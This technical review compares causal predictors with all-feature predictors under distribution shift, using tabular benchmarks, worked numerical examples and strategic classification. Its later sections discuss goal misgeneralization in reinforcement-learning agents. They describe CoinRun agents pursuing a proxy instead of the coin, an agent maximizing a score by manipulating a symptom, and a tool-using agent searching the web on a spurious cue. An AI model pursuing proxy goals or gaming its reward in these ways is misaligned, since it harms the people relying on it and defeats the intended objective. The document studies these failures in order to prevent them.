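In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on 15 tabular tasks, though methods that need several training domains could run on only 10. No method consistently beat standard ensembles of decision trees. Some robustness methods reduced the drop in accuracy between domains, but by lowering accuracy in the training domain, without raising it in the new one.

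The causal guarantee concerns worst-case performance, and average scores could hide an advantage there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its method, which tries to separate causal from anticausal mechanisms, had better accuracy in the worst domain than every rival it was compared with, but was only competitive on average. Nastl and Hardt used one out-of-domain test set per task, so they could not have detected such a benefit.

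### Searching for causes

Causal discovery algorithms try to work out from data which variables influence which. Nastl and Hardt ran three of them: invariant causal prediction, PC and FCI. PC infers the direction of influence from which variables become independent once others are known. FCI extends PC to cases where some common causes are missing from the data.

| Algorithm | Tasks where it ran | Tasks where it returned any causes |
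| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

The causal discovery algorithms returned few causes, and those were often doubtful. For diabetes, PC and FCI both returned only high blood pressure, an anticausal feature. For income, PC returned age, occupation, working hours and health insurance through an employer. The first three are plausible, but the insurance probably comes with the job and doesn't raise pay. Another algorithm, which needed too much memory to run on more than a small sample, returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

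Models trained on the features the algorithms returned never outperformed those trained on the arguably causal list. Because the algorithms so rarely found correct causes, these results provide little evidence about how useful correct causes would be. They are evidence against a version of the safety proposal in which a system infers causes from passively recorded data.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

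Reddy and colleagues reused Nastl and Hardt's feature lists on eight TableShift tasks with five training methods. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy in percent. Group DRO gives extra weight to the training domains with the largest errors.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network with ERM | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
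| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strict causal set did worst with every method, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt. The arguably causal set did slightly better than all features with three of the five methods. The margins are about one percentage point or less, and the scores are averages over five random settings, without tuning. These results suggest that leaving out the least plausible causes does little harm and may sometimes help, while keeping only a strict list of causes leaves out too much useful information.

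*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result in favour of causal structure on tabular data. Its system builds new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns or taking a logarithm. It first runs a causal discovery algorithm and groups the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Reinforcement-learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how. They earn reward for improving the predictions, and a bonus for doing so with likely causes. They can still use features outside the causal groups.

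Malarkkan and colleagues tested the system on US census data from the survey that supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect predictor. Each cell shows the score before and after the shift.

| Shift | Original features | Features built without causal guidance | CAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
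| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE lost between 4.9% and 8.6% of its score, while the original features lost between 13.2% and 17.7%. CAFE also had the highest score after every shift, so it did not trade accuracy for stability. The differences are large, but they come from only three shifts and have no error bars. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain is due to causal guidance. The original features had no constructed features added, so some of CAFE's advantage over them could come from the added features alone. The rival system without causal guidance did worse than the original features after all three shifts, so it is a weak baseline.

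A better comparison would be CAFE against a copy of itself with the causal step removed. Malarkkan and colleagues ran that comparison without a distribution shift. When they replaced the causal groups with groups based on correlation, the score fell by 8% on one dataset and 3% on another. They also tested CAFE when its assumptions fail. Its advantage over the competing method shrank from 4.3% to 1.2% as they removed more of the true causes from the data, and disappeared when they strongly changed the target's own mechanism.

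CAFE's results do not contradict Nastl and Hardt's, because CAFE is not a causal predictor in their sense. It uses an estimated causal graph to guide its search for useful features, and can depart from the graph when the data don't support it. If its results hold up, they support giving a system causal knowledge while letting it use all other available information.

Huang et al. (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report an advantage for causal features in a very different setting, predicting how a language model would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Predictions based on internal variables that play a causal role in the model's behaviour beat predictions from features chosen without regard to cause. This is evidence that causal features can be valuable when researchers can identify them well. Researchers can inspect and experiment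 on a language model's computations, whereas Nastl and Hardt had to judge the causes of diabetes from published research and a few survey questions.

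## Why predictors using all features won

Symptoms and other non-causal features can carry information about causes that nobody recorded, and a causal predictor leaves that information out. On the benchmarks, most of it seems to have stayed useful in the new domains, so excluding it reduced accuracy and provided little protection. Doubtful causal labels and a shortage of varied training domains probably contributed too, and several of these explanations can be true of the same dataset.

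### Causes missing from the data

A health survey can't record everything that leads to diabetes, such as every relevant gene. An invented example shows how a symptom can make up for the gap. Let X be a recorded cause of Y, U an unrecorded cause, and S a symptom:

```
Y = X + U
S = cY + N
```

X, U and the symptom's noise N are independent, with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 0.25. The number c measures how strongly the symptom responds to Y and is 1 in training.

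The best prediction from the recorded cause alone is X. It leaves out U, so its mean squared error is 1 for every c. In training, S − X equals U + N, a noisy measurement of the unrecorded cause. Least squares gives that measurement a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the all-feature predictor is X + 0.8(S − X). For any c, its mean squared error is (1 − 0.8c)² + 0.64(c − 1)² + 0.16, where the terms come from U, X and N respectively.

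| Symptom's response after the shift | Causal predictor | All-feature predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c = 1, as in training | 1 | 0.2 |
| c = 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| c = 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| c = −1 | 1 | 5.96 |

The causal predictor predicts better than the one using all features only when c is below about 0.32 or above about 1.93, so the symptom can lose about two-thirds of its response before using it does more harm than good. If there were no unrecorded cause, X would equal Y and the symptom would not improve the prediction.

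Unrecorded causes can shift too. Suppose c stays at 1 but the average of U rises from 0 to 2 in the new domain. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5, even though Y still equals X + U and the target's mechanism is therefore unchanged. The all-feature predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.36, because the symptom rises along with U.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, treat missing causes as a general reason for causal predictors to lose. If C stands for the recorded causes and e for the environment, then:

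Pₑ(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) Pₑ(U | C) dU

The mechanism P(Y | C, U) is the same in every environment, but the distribution of the unrecorded causes U can differ. The relation between the recorded causes C and the target Y can therefore change, so the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

Their own example includes a proxy for the hidden cause, meaning a feature that depends on the hidden cause but is not an effect of the target. They prove that when the hidden cause's average shifts, the proxy can only become more valuable. The proxy does harm only if something adds enough noise to the proxy itself. By their formula, if the training data contain no such shifts, the variance of the proxy's own noise has to more than triple before leaving the proxy out is better.

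Methods that look for invariance also fail when causes are missing. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from four weather measurements, which leave out much of what drives rentals, such as the hour of the day. They treated each day as an environment. Invariant causal prediction found no set of measurements with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted the same average every time. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares on all four measurements.

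*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* proves that a predictor using only some of the causes can be invariant across every training domain and still fail in deployment, if a new shift affects a cause it leaves out.

A cause can also be in the data but measured too poorly to be of much use. For example, a dataset may record whether somebody used to smoke but not how much. Machlanski and colleagues point out that symptoms may be the better basis for prediction if a dataset records them clearly but records the causes with a lot of noise.

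Missing causes would explain the most surprising benchmark result, that adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. For example, high blood pressure can indicate diabetes that came from causes the survey did not record. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody knows which causes the 16 tasks leave out. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Malarkkan and colleagues, whose causally guided system lost most of its advantage as they removed true causes from the data.

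### Shifts that left the other features working

Missing causes explain why non-causal features help within the training domain. Those features help in a new domain only if their relation to the target still holds there.

Machlanski and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Nastl and Hardt's published plots of how much concept shift each feature undergoes between domains. They chose income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where causal predictors trailed by the most. In all three, many of the non-causal features had little or no concept shift. A model that used them was relying on associations that still held in the new domain, which helps explain why it did better.

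They add that a larger set of features is more likely to include some stable ones, which favours the all-feature predictor when the shift is ordinary.

To show a case where using only the causal feature works better, they generated artificial data from y = ax + s(b · r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r is a group of non-causal features. In training, s was 1. Linear regression on all the features beat regression on x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but did worse when s changed to −1.

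The simulation shows what happens when a feature's contribution changes sign, and the result would be the same if the causal labels were swapped. In the equation, r contributes to y in the same way as x, and any feature whose contribution reverses will mislead a model that relies on it. The simulation also tests only the two extremes. If x and r are independent, a short calculation shows that dropping r starts to help at s = 0.5, when half of the association has disappeared.

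*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) provides better evidence on how strong a shift has to be for other methods to beat ERM. The study added spurious correlations of varying strength to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. Methods designed to generalize across domains beat ERM by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance once it reversed. The other methods still performed far below an ideal model that ignored the correlation.

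### Domains that contain the same people in different proportions

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why one predictor might be best everywhere. They consider domains that are positive reweightings of one another. For a survey, this means that every combination of answers that occurs in one domain occurs in the others, and people who give the same answers have the same chance of diabetes in each. The domains differ only in how common each combination is. The best yes-or-no prediction for each combination is then the same in all the domains.

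Standard models often come close to that best prediction on tables with few features, so Nastl and Hardt recommend approximating it as closely as possible there, using all available features. Accuracy can still fall in a new domain just because it contains more borderline cases, so the accuracy losses in these benchmarks don't show that any relation between the features and the target changed.

Causal predictors lack this protection. In the earlier diabetes figures, 34% of people in the training region have high blood pressure. About 21% of them have diabetes, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Suppose a clinic recruits more people with high blood pressure, so that they make up 68% of its patients. About 15% of the clinic's patients then have diabetes, instead of 10%. A model that uses blood pressure still gives the right risk for each group, but a model that ignores it can't account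 for the change and will underestimate the risk.

Reweighting plausibly explains many shifts between regions or survey groups. One could test this by training a second model on data from the new domain and checking whether it does better there than the imported one. If reweighting is the whole explanation and the imported model is close to optimal, the second model should do almost no better.

### Features that may not be causes

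Machlanski and colleagues also drew a more serious criticism from the same plots. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, or arguably causal, were among those with the largest concept shifts. For income, these included place of birth and race. For public health insurance, they included age, difficulty seeing and difficulty remembering. If these features were the causes, their relation to the target should, in theory, have been stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude either that the labels are wrong or that unmeasured factors influence both the features and the target.

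Both are likely to some extent. Nastl and Hardt say that they probably made some mistakes and that the relations might be confounded. A measure that takes one feature at a time can also register a concept shift for a third reason, which is that the theory guarantees stability only given all the causal parents together. If people of a given age have less education in one region than in another, the relation between age and income will differ between the regions, even if age and education both cause income and nothing is missing from the data. Similarly, in the clinic example, the risk among former smokers would change even though nothing about smoking had changed.

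Correctly labeling the causal features would not guarantee stability either. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California. Class size can be a cause in both states even though its effect depends on the surroundings. They cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people assume.

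Mislabelled features alone probably don't explain the result. If a few wrong labels had been the main problem, some of the other feature selections that Nastl and Hardt tried should have beaten the full set, and almost none did. But those checks don't address missing causes, because selecting different features from a survey can't add a cause that the survey didn't cover.

Both papers accept the theory and doubt that its assumptions hold in these data. They disagree about whether the experiment tested causal predictors at all. It did for somebody choosing a model for census data, because real lists of causes will have the same faults as those in the experiment, but it is a much weaker test of a system that has the right causes.

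Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods succeed. One candidate they mention is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system, which can alter how staff record a patient's condition without altering the condition itself. Others are datasets of photographs, including one of wild animals.

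### Benchmarks that never reverse a spurious correlation

Suitable datasets are also lacking outside tabular data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks for generalization to new domains do not contain the shifts they are supposed to test.

Salaudeen and colleagues start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one. If the better models owed their lead to a spurious correlation that reversed in the new domain, they should do worse there. So where accuracy on the line holds, relying on spurious correlations probably isn't lowering models' accuracy in the new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose that reliance, and show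 that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the workshop paper that preceded this work, describes such a shift as one where the non-causal correlations either reverse or become much noisier relative to the signal they carry. In the worked example above, halving the symptom's response is a real concept shift, but it is not enough, because the all-feature predictor still has the lower error.

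Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined showed accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that the datasets came from the DomainBed and WILDS collections, and that the team also found spurious correlations in a set of two million public comments on news sites. To build better benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual associations.

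A case from medicine shows this kind of failure. In a set of lung images, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model trained on those images learned to look for the tube, so it could miss untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the disease, and it predicts the disease very well in those images but not when the model is used as intended, to diagnose new patients.

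This audit covered images and text, so it doesn't directly show that the 16 tabular tasks have the same defect. They do share its main symptom, which is that all-feature models were the most accurate in both the old and new domains. Counting a benchmark as good only when relying on spurious correlations does harm also risks circular reasoning, because models that avoid those correlations will then tend to do well on good benchmarks by construction. Such benchmarks are useful for testing whether a method works when proxies fail, but not for estimating how often proxies fail in practice.

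Later work suggests that harmful shifts may be common but hidden by averages. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that searches a test set for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). In widely used benchmarks, they found groups where the models that were more accurate in training were less accurate after the shift. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

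The groups had recognizable common features, which chance doesn't easily explain, even though a search for exceptions will usually find some by chance. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall but did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

The worked example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose the symptom's response reverses (c = −1) for a fraction p of people in the new domain, while c stays at 1 for the rest. The all-feature predictor's average error is then 0.2 + 5.76p. This is lower than the causal predictor's average error as long as p is below about 14%, even though the all-feature predictor's error for the people affected is almost six times the causal predictor's.

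How closely a model fits its training data can also determine whether a dataset reveals a harmful correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label, and weakened that correlation in the test data. When few training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate in training were also more accurate in the test. With many wrong labels, the relation became negative. It turned positive again when training stopped early, before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

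### Choosing features without knowing the shift

Either set of features can be the better one, and Zuo and Wang built a system that chooses between them in a new environment. It measures properties of the unlabelled data there, such as how much each feature varies and how strongly the features correlate, and uses what it learned from earlier environments to decide which features to keep.

A system that could drop unreliable features reduced the mean squared error on the bicycle data from 35.1 to 33.8. On US census income data, with each state as an environment, it reduced the error from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a small change compared with the variation between groups of states. The census result fits the view that useful associations in such data seldom break down from place to place.

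The approach can't always work, because the recorded features don't always reveal whether a model should keep a proxy or drop it. Extra variation in a hidden cause makes its proxy more informative, so a model should keep the proxy, whereas extra noise in the proxy makes it less informative, and a model should drop it if there is enough noise. Zuo and Wang show that both changes can produce exactly the same distribution of recorded features, so no rule based on those features alone can choose correctly in both cases. The system also can't learn when to drop a proxy unless the proxy fails in some of the training environments.

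Enough labelled examples from the new domain would resolve the ambiguity. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how many are needed. It gives two reasons why invariant predictors often lose to ERM in practice: the training domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the new domain.

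They illustrate the second problem with skin cancer. Suppose two groups of patients have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom looks but not another. The causes alone have a stable relation to the disease. So do the causes together with the unaffected symptom, and that larger set predicts the disease better. A developer who doesn't know which symptoms shift must find out which of several candidate sets is best.

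For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reliably match the best of M candidates only if the gap in error between that candidate and the others is at least of the order of (log M)/n, where n is the number of labelled examples from the new domain. If the gap is smaller, even unlimited data from the old domains is not enough. If the gap is large enough, old data is plentiful and the features have not shifted too far, knowing the candidate sets can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

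Larger shifts produce larger gaps between the two predictors' errors. In the worked example, the errors differ by 0.32 at c = 0.5 and by 4.96 at c = −1. Ignoring constants, it would take about 15 times as many labelled examples to tell which predictor is better after the milder shift as after the more severe one. Causal knowledge is therefore easiest to exploit when the shift is severe, but the benchmarks mostly tested it on mild shifts, where it helps least.

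Another weakness of methods that train for invariance is that, with only a few domains, nobody can verify a condition sufficient for generalization. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sufficient conditions from necessary ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a model will generalize if it is optimal on training domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. In CoinRun, those domains would include levels with the coin far from the end.

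Generalization also requires the model's internal representation to keep all the information about the causes. A penalty that makes domains look alike can remove some of that information along with the spurious features. Vuong and colleagues argue that this is why such methods often fail to beat ERM. If they are right, these methods score poorly partly because they lose information about the causes, and their scores aren't evidence that relying on causes is a mistake.

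### When the result should recur

An all-feature predictor should beat a causal predictor again wherever the non-causal features add information about the target and the shift leaves enough of it intact. In another setting, the conditions to check are:

- The inputs leave out some causes of the target, or record them badly, and other inputs carry information about what is missing.
- The non-causal inputs keep most of their relation to the target after the shift. The relation may weaken, but it doesn't reverse or pass the crossover point, which in the worked example comes after the symptom has lost about two-thirds of its response.
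- The new domain contains familiar combinations of inputs in different proportions, and each combination still implies the same chance of the outcome.
- The target's own mechanism changes between domains, or its unrecorded causes do, so that the causal predictor isn't stable either.
- The causal features are partly wrong, or the training domains vary too little for a learner to tell causes from proxies.
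- The score is an average, and the cases in which a proxy fails are too few or too mild to outweigh the cases in which it helps.

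## How a training reward differs from a tabular target

Predictors that used all features did better on the benchmarks than causal predictors, largely because the non-causal features carried information that the recorded causes lacked. With a programmed reward, the causes alone can be enough to predict it. CoinRun, for example, gives reward only for touching the coin and adds no noise, so a predictor that can observe the touch needs no other input.

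Most of the conditions behind the benchmark result therefore don't hold in CoinRun:

| Condition | Diabetes survey | CoinRun reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some causes are missing or badly recorded | Yes | No, if the agent can see the coin |
| Non-causal features keep their relation to the target | Mostly | No, once the coin moves |
| New cases are familiar ones in different proportions | Plausibly | No, training never shows the end of a level without a coin |
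| The target's own mechanism changes | Possibly | No |
| Some causal labels are wrong | Probably | No, the designer wrote the reward |
| Training varies too little to separate causes from proxies | Partly | Yes, completely |

### A reward with no missing causes

The worked example about missing causes had a target Y = X + U, with a recorded cause X and an unrecorded cause U, and a symptom S = cY + N. X had variance 1, N had variance 0.25, and c was 1 in training. Now let U have variance v instead of 1. The all-feature predictor is X + w(S − X). In training S − X equals U + N, and least squares sets w to the share of its variance that comes from U:

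w = v / (v + 0.25)

The table shows what happens to the mean squared errors as the unrecorded cause matters less.

| v | Weight w on S | Causal predictor | All features, in training | All features, if the symptom reverses (c = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.625 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A programmed reward that the agent can fully observe corresponds to the bottom row. Least squares then gives the symptom no weight, although nothing in the method refers to causes. Zuo and Wang likewise say that ERM can coincide with causal prediction if the data include all the causal parents.

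So the benchmark result gives no reason to expect that relying on causes will reduce accuracy here. But the example also suggests that models might learn the causes through ordinary training, which would make causal methods unnecessary.

That second conclusion doesn't extend far beyond linear regression. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call invariant features "fully informative" if the other inputs add nothing about the target once those features are known. In linear regression, ERM generalizes when the invariant features are fully informative and fails when they are not, but in classification it can fail even when they are fully informative. Classification is the closer comparison here because the agent either has or hasn't touched the coin.

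Their simplest example has a cause that is 0 or 1, a label that copies it, and a symptom that usually agrees with both. Every classifier that gives the cause more weight than the symptom gets every training case right, and more training environments don't rule any of them out. Suppose a classifier gives the cause a weight of 1 and the symptom a weight of 0.5, and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 0.75. It is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so its answers on those inputs can't reveal that it depends on the symptom. But if the symptom takes the value 3 after deployment, the total is at least 1.5 and the answer is "yes" even when the cause is absent.

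Training can also favour the symptom when no information is missing. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained classifiers to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. They added a feature representing background colour, whose correlation with the class in training was reversed in the test. The images alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly in training. Even so, the stronger the training correlation was, the worse the classifier did in the test.

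One reason is that ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), is slow to drop a symptom. Ahuja and colleagues compare ERM with a version that adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output, using a simple example in which the symptom agrees with the label 90% of the time. They calculate that by the time the penalized version has reduced the symptom's weight to 0.1% of the cause's, the symptom's weight under ERM is still at least 9% of the cause's.

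### Data that fit more than one goal

In CoinRun's original levels, the proxy is an exact copy of the cause. This corresponds to setting both v and the symptom's noise to zero, which makes Y, X and S equal in training. The predictor (1 − w)X + wS then has zero training error for every w. If the symptom reverses, the error is 4w², which is 0 for a predictor that relies only on the cause (w = 0) and 4 for one that relies only on the symptom (w = 1).

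The data do not determine w, so its value depends on other factors. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gives w = ½ if both weights start at zero. If S is recorded in units that make it three times as large, 90% of the prediction comes from S, even though the units have nothing to do with what causes Y. In a neural network, similar influences include how simple a feature is and how often it is available. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, both because they are simpler and because they are available more often.

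*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines this situation in general terms. A set of training environments is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies in every one of them. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some other environment, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. The paper proves that if training is ambiguous in this way, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that pursues Ũ elsewhere.

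The result is about what is possible, like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare distinguishing levels. It can't be used to predict how often agents learn the wrong goal. Estimating that takes experiments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, evaluates agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each.

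Ambiguity can cause trouble even when it is imperfect. If the symptom has a little noise, with variance 0.01, and X still determines Y completely, the best predictor ignores the symptom. But a predictor that relies entirely on the symptom has an error of only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could end with either predictor.

In CoinRun, the cause predicts the reward perfectly, but nothing in the original levels distinguishes the cause from the proxy. The problem on the benchmarks was different, because the listed causes didn't predict the target well enough.

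The designer knows the cause because they wrote the reward. But the benchmark remedy of deleting the other inputs would not work here, because an agent that could see only the coin would run into the enemies and obstacles. The designer can instead move the coin during training, restrict the inputs of a reward predictor, or have the agent plan with the reward program itself. The agent can then still use everything on the screen to decide how to move.

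### Predicting an outcome and bringing it about

High blood pressure helps predict diabetes, but a drug that lowers blood pressure doesn't cure diabetes. A symptom is useful for prediction as long as it correlates with the target, while an agent choosing what to change can use it only if changing it also changes the target.

With v = 1, the all-feature predictor in the worked example is 0.2X + 0.8S. Suppose an agent uses this prediction as a score to maximize. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, which raises S by 1, so the score goes up by 1. Raising S directly by 1 adds 0.8 to the score and nothing to Y. The agent will therefore work on S whenever raising S by 1 takes less than 80% of the effort of raising X by 1. If the score were the causal predictor instead, changing S would not affect it.

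Actions of this kind are also the shifts for which the causal guarantee was proved, in which a feature is set from outside to a chosen value. Such shifts seldom occur between two groups of survey respondents, but an agent causes one whenever it acts directly on a feature. The CoinRun agent, for instance, makes "at the right-hand end" true by running there, but it gets no reward unless the coin is there too. The benchmarks contained few such shifts because the models made predictions about people and nobody acted on those predictions.

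Research on strategic classification studies decision rules, such as a bank's rule for granting loans, whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this will contribute more. They will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but will only be gaming the rule if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The same data on past applicants could fit either explanation.

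Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the change in the average true outcome Y after people respond to the rule. They prove that designing rules with a positive improvement is at least as hard as working out the direction of causal arrows. A procedure that always finds such a rule when one exists could also determine whether A causes B or B causes A. The test treats B as the outcome and lets people change only A. If A causes B, the procedure will find a rule that improves B. If B causes A, changing A does not affect B, so the procedure will report failure. Repeating this for each pair of linked variables gives the direction of every arrow. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average.

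Observational data alone can't in general determine those directions, so designing good incentives requires experiments or causal knowledge from elsewhere. This is compatible with the benchmark study's result, because causal knowledge can be unnecessary for predicting well and still be necessary for choosing what people or agents should try to change.

However, a rule can produce improvement without using causal features. Miller and colleagues give an example with a cause X, an outcome Y = X + noise and a symptom Z = Y + noise, where the rule rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people will raise both, and Y will rise with X. A proxy can therefore be a safe target if the easiest way to achieve it involves achieving the intended outcome. This was true in CoinRun's original levels, where the agent couldn't finish a level without touching the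 coin.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows how a causal rule can become better once people respond to it. In the paper's example, income and an unobserved factor affect whether a borrower repays, while education is associated with repayment only because both depend on social background.

Some invented figures show how their main result works. Suppose borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least 30,000, and those without it repay only if they earn at least 40,000. The bank can't see who has support, so it can't tell whether someone earning between those amounts will repay. It lends only to people who earn at least 40,000, and each applicant is able and willing to raise their income by up to 10,000 to get a loan. Everyone who starts between 30,000 and 40,000 then moves up to 40,000 and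 repays. Anyone who starts below 30,000 can't reach 40,000 and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes.

The rule also makes no mistakes if applicants can raise their income by more than 10,000. But if nobody responded to the rule, it would wrongly refuse everyone who has support and an income between 30,000 and 40,000. A benchmark based on past applicants would therefore underrate it. If the rule also gave credit for education, some applicants would get a certificate instead of raising their income, receive the loan and default.

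Góis and colleagues prove that such an error-free causal rule exists if the uncertain region is bounded and people can afford to leave it. These are demanding assumptions, and the paper lists them as limitations. Where outcomes are partly random, they prove something weaker. The loss after people respond has three parts:

- the information that the classifier lacks
- the error from applying relations learned before people responded
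- the randomness that no classifier can remove

When nobody responds to the model, a causal classifier has a higher loss than one that uses all features. When people do respond, the causal classifier's loss stays bounded because their responses add nothing to it, while the all-feature classifier's loss can grow without limit. Nobody in the benchmark data was responding to the model, so the benchmarks mostly measured the loss without such responses.

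In simulations, Góis and colleagues searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest errors after people responded to it. As people became willing to spend more on changing their features, the best classifier put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. When people were willing to spend more than the classifier was designed for, the causal classifier stayed optimal, while the all-feature classifier made errors. The people were simulated, though the paper reports similar results with real-world data for the observed feature.

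The comparison between an agent in training and a loan applicant has limits. An applicant knows the bank's rule and tries to satisfy it, while a misgeneralizing agent follows a goal that training has given it. But both apply effort to whatever the score or goal refers to, and more effort makes a non-causal feature a worse guide to the outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also points out that acting on causal features changes the outcomes as well as the inputs. A more capable agent can therefore produce a larger shift than any difference between two states in a survey.

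### Average error and the harm from a wrong goal

The benchmarks scored models by average accuracy, so a right prediction about one patient could offset a wrong one about another. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do far more harm than one wrong prediction because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Even judged by average performance, the case for using non-causal features weakens as the causes become more complete. In the worked example, using the symptom helped on average if it reversed in fewer than about 14% of cases. That limit falls to about 8% with v = 0.25 and about 5% with v = 0.01. If the symptom is an exact copy of a fully observed cause, using it gains nothing in training, so even a tiny share of reversed cases makes it a bad choice. An evaluator who cares more about harm in those cases will set a lower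 limit in every row.

Average error can hide reliance on a proxy in agents as well as in predictors. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to decide when to search the web partly based on a cue in the question. When the cue appeared in a math problem that needed code, the agent searched the web instead. The paper therefore compares the average error with the error in the worst group of cases.

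Definitions of goal misgeneralization don't specify how badly an agent must perform to qualify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not "low reward". Friedl and colleagues require the agent's policies to be "very suboptimal" by the training objective but likewise set no threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) over all levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average true return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those levels. If an agent ignores the coin, an adversary that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret will choose those where the coin is far from the end, so training on them penalizes the proxy. Minimizing regret works better than maximizing the worst-case return because some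 levels give every agent a low return, and an adversary trying to minimize return could choose those instead of the ones that expose the proxy.

This method requires no causal graph or list of causes. But the adversary changes the coin's position and leaves the rest of the level alone, as an experimenter would to find the cause of the reward. The guarantee assumes that training can include levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and that the reward is still correct in those levels.

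### Causes that the agent can't see

A reward program can have complete, noise-free causes that never appear in the agent's observations. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded based on a dust sensor in the floor that the robot can't read. It then has to judge by how the floor looks, much as a model might have to predict diabetes from a survey. In the terms of the worked example, v is again above zero, so ordinary training favors using the symptom.

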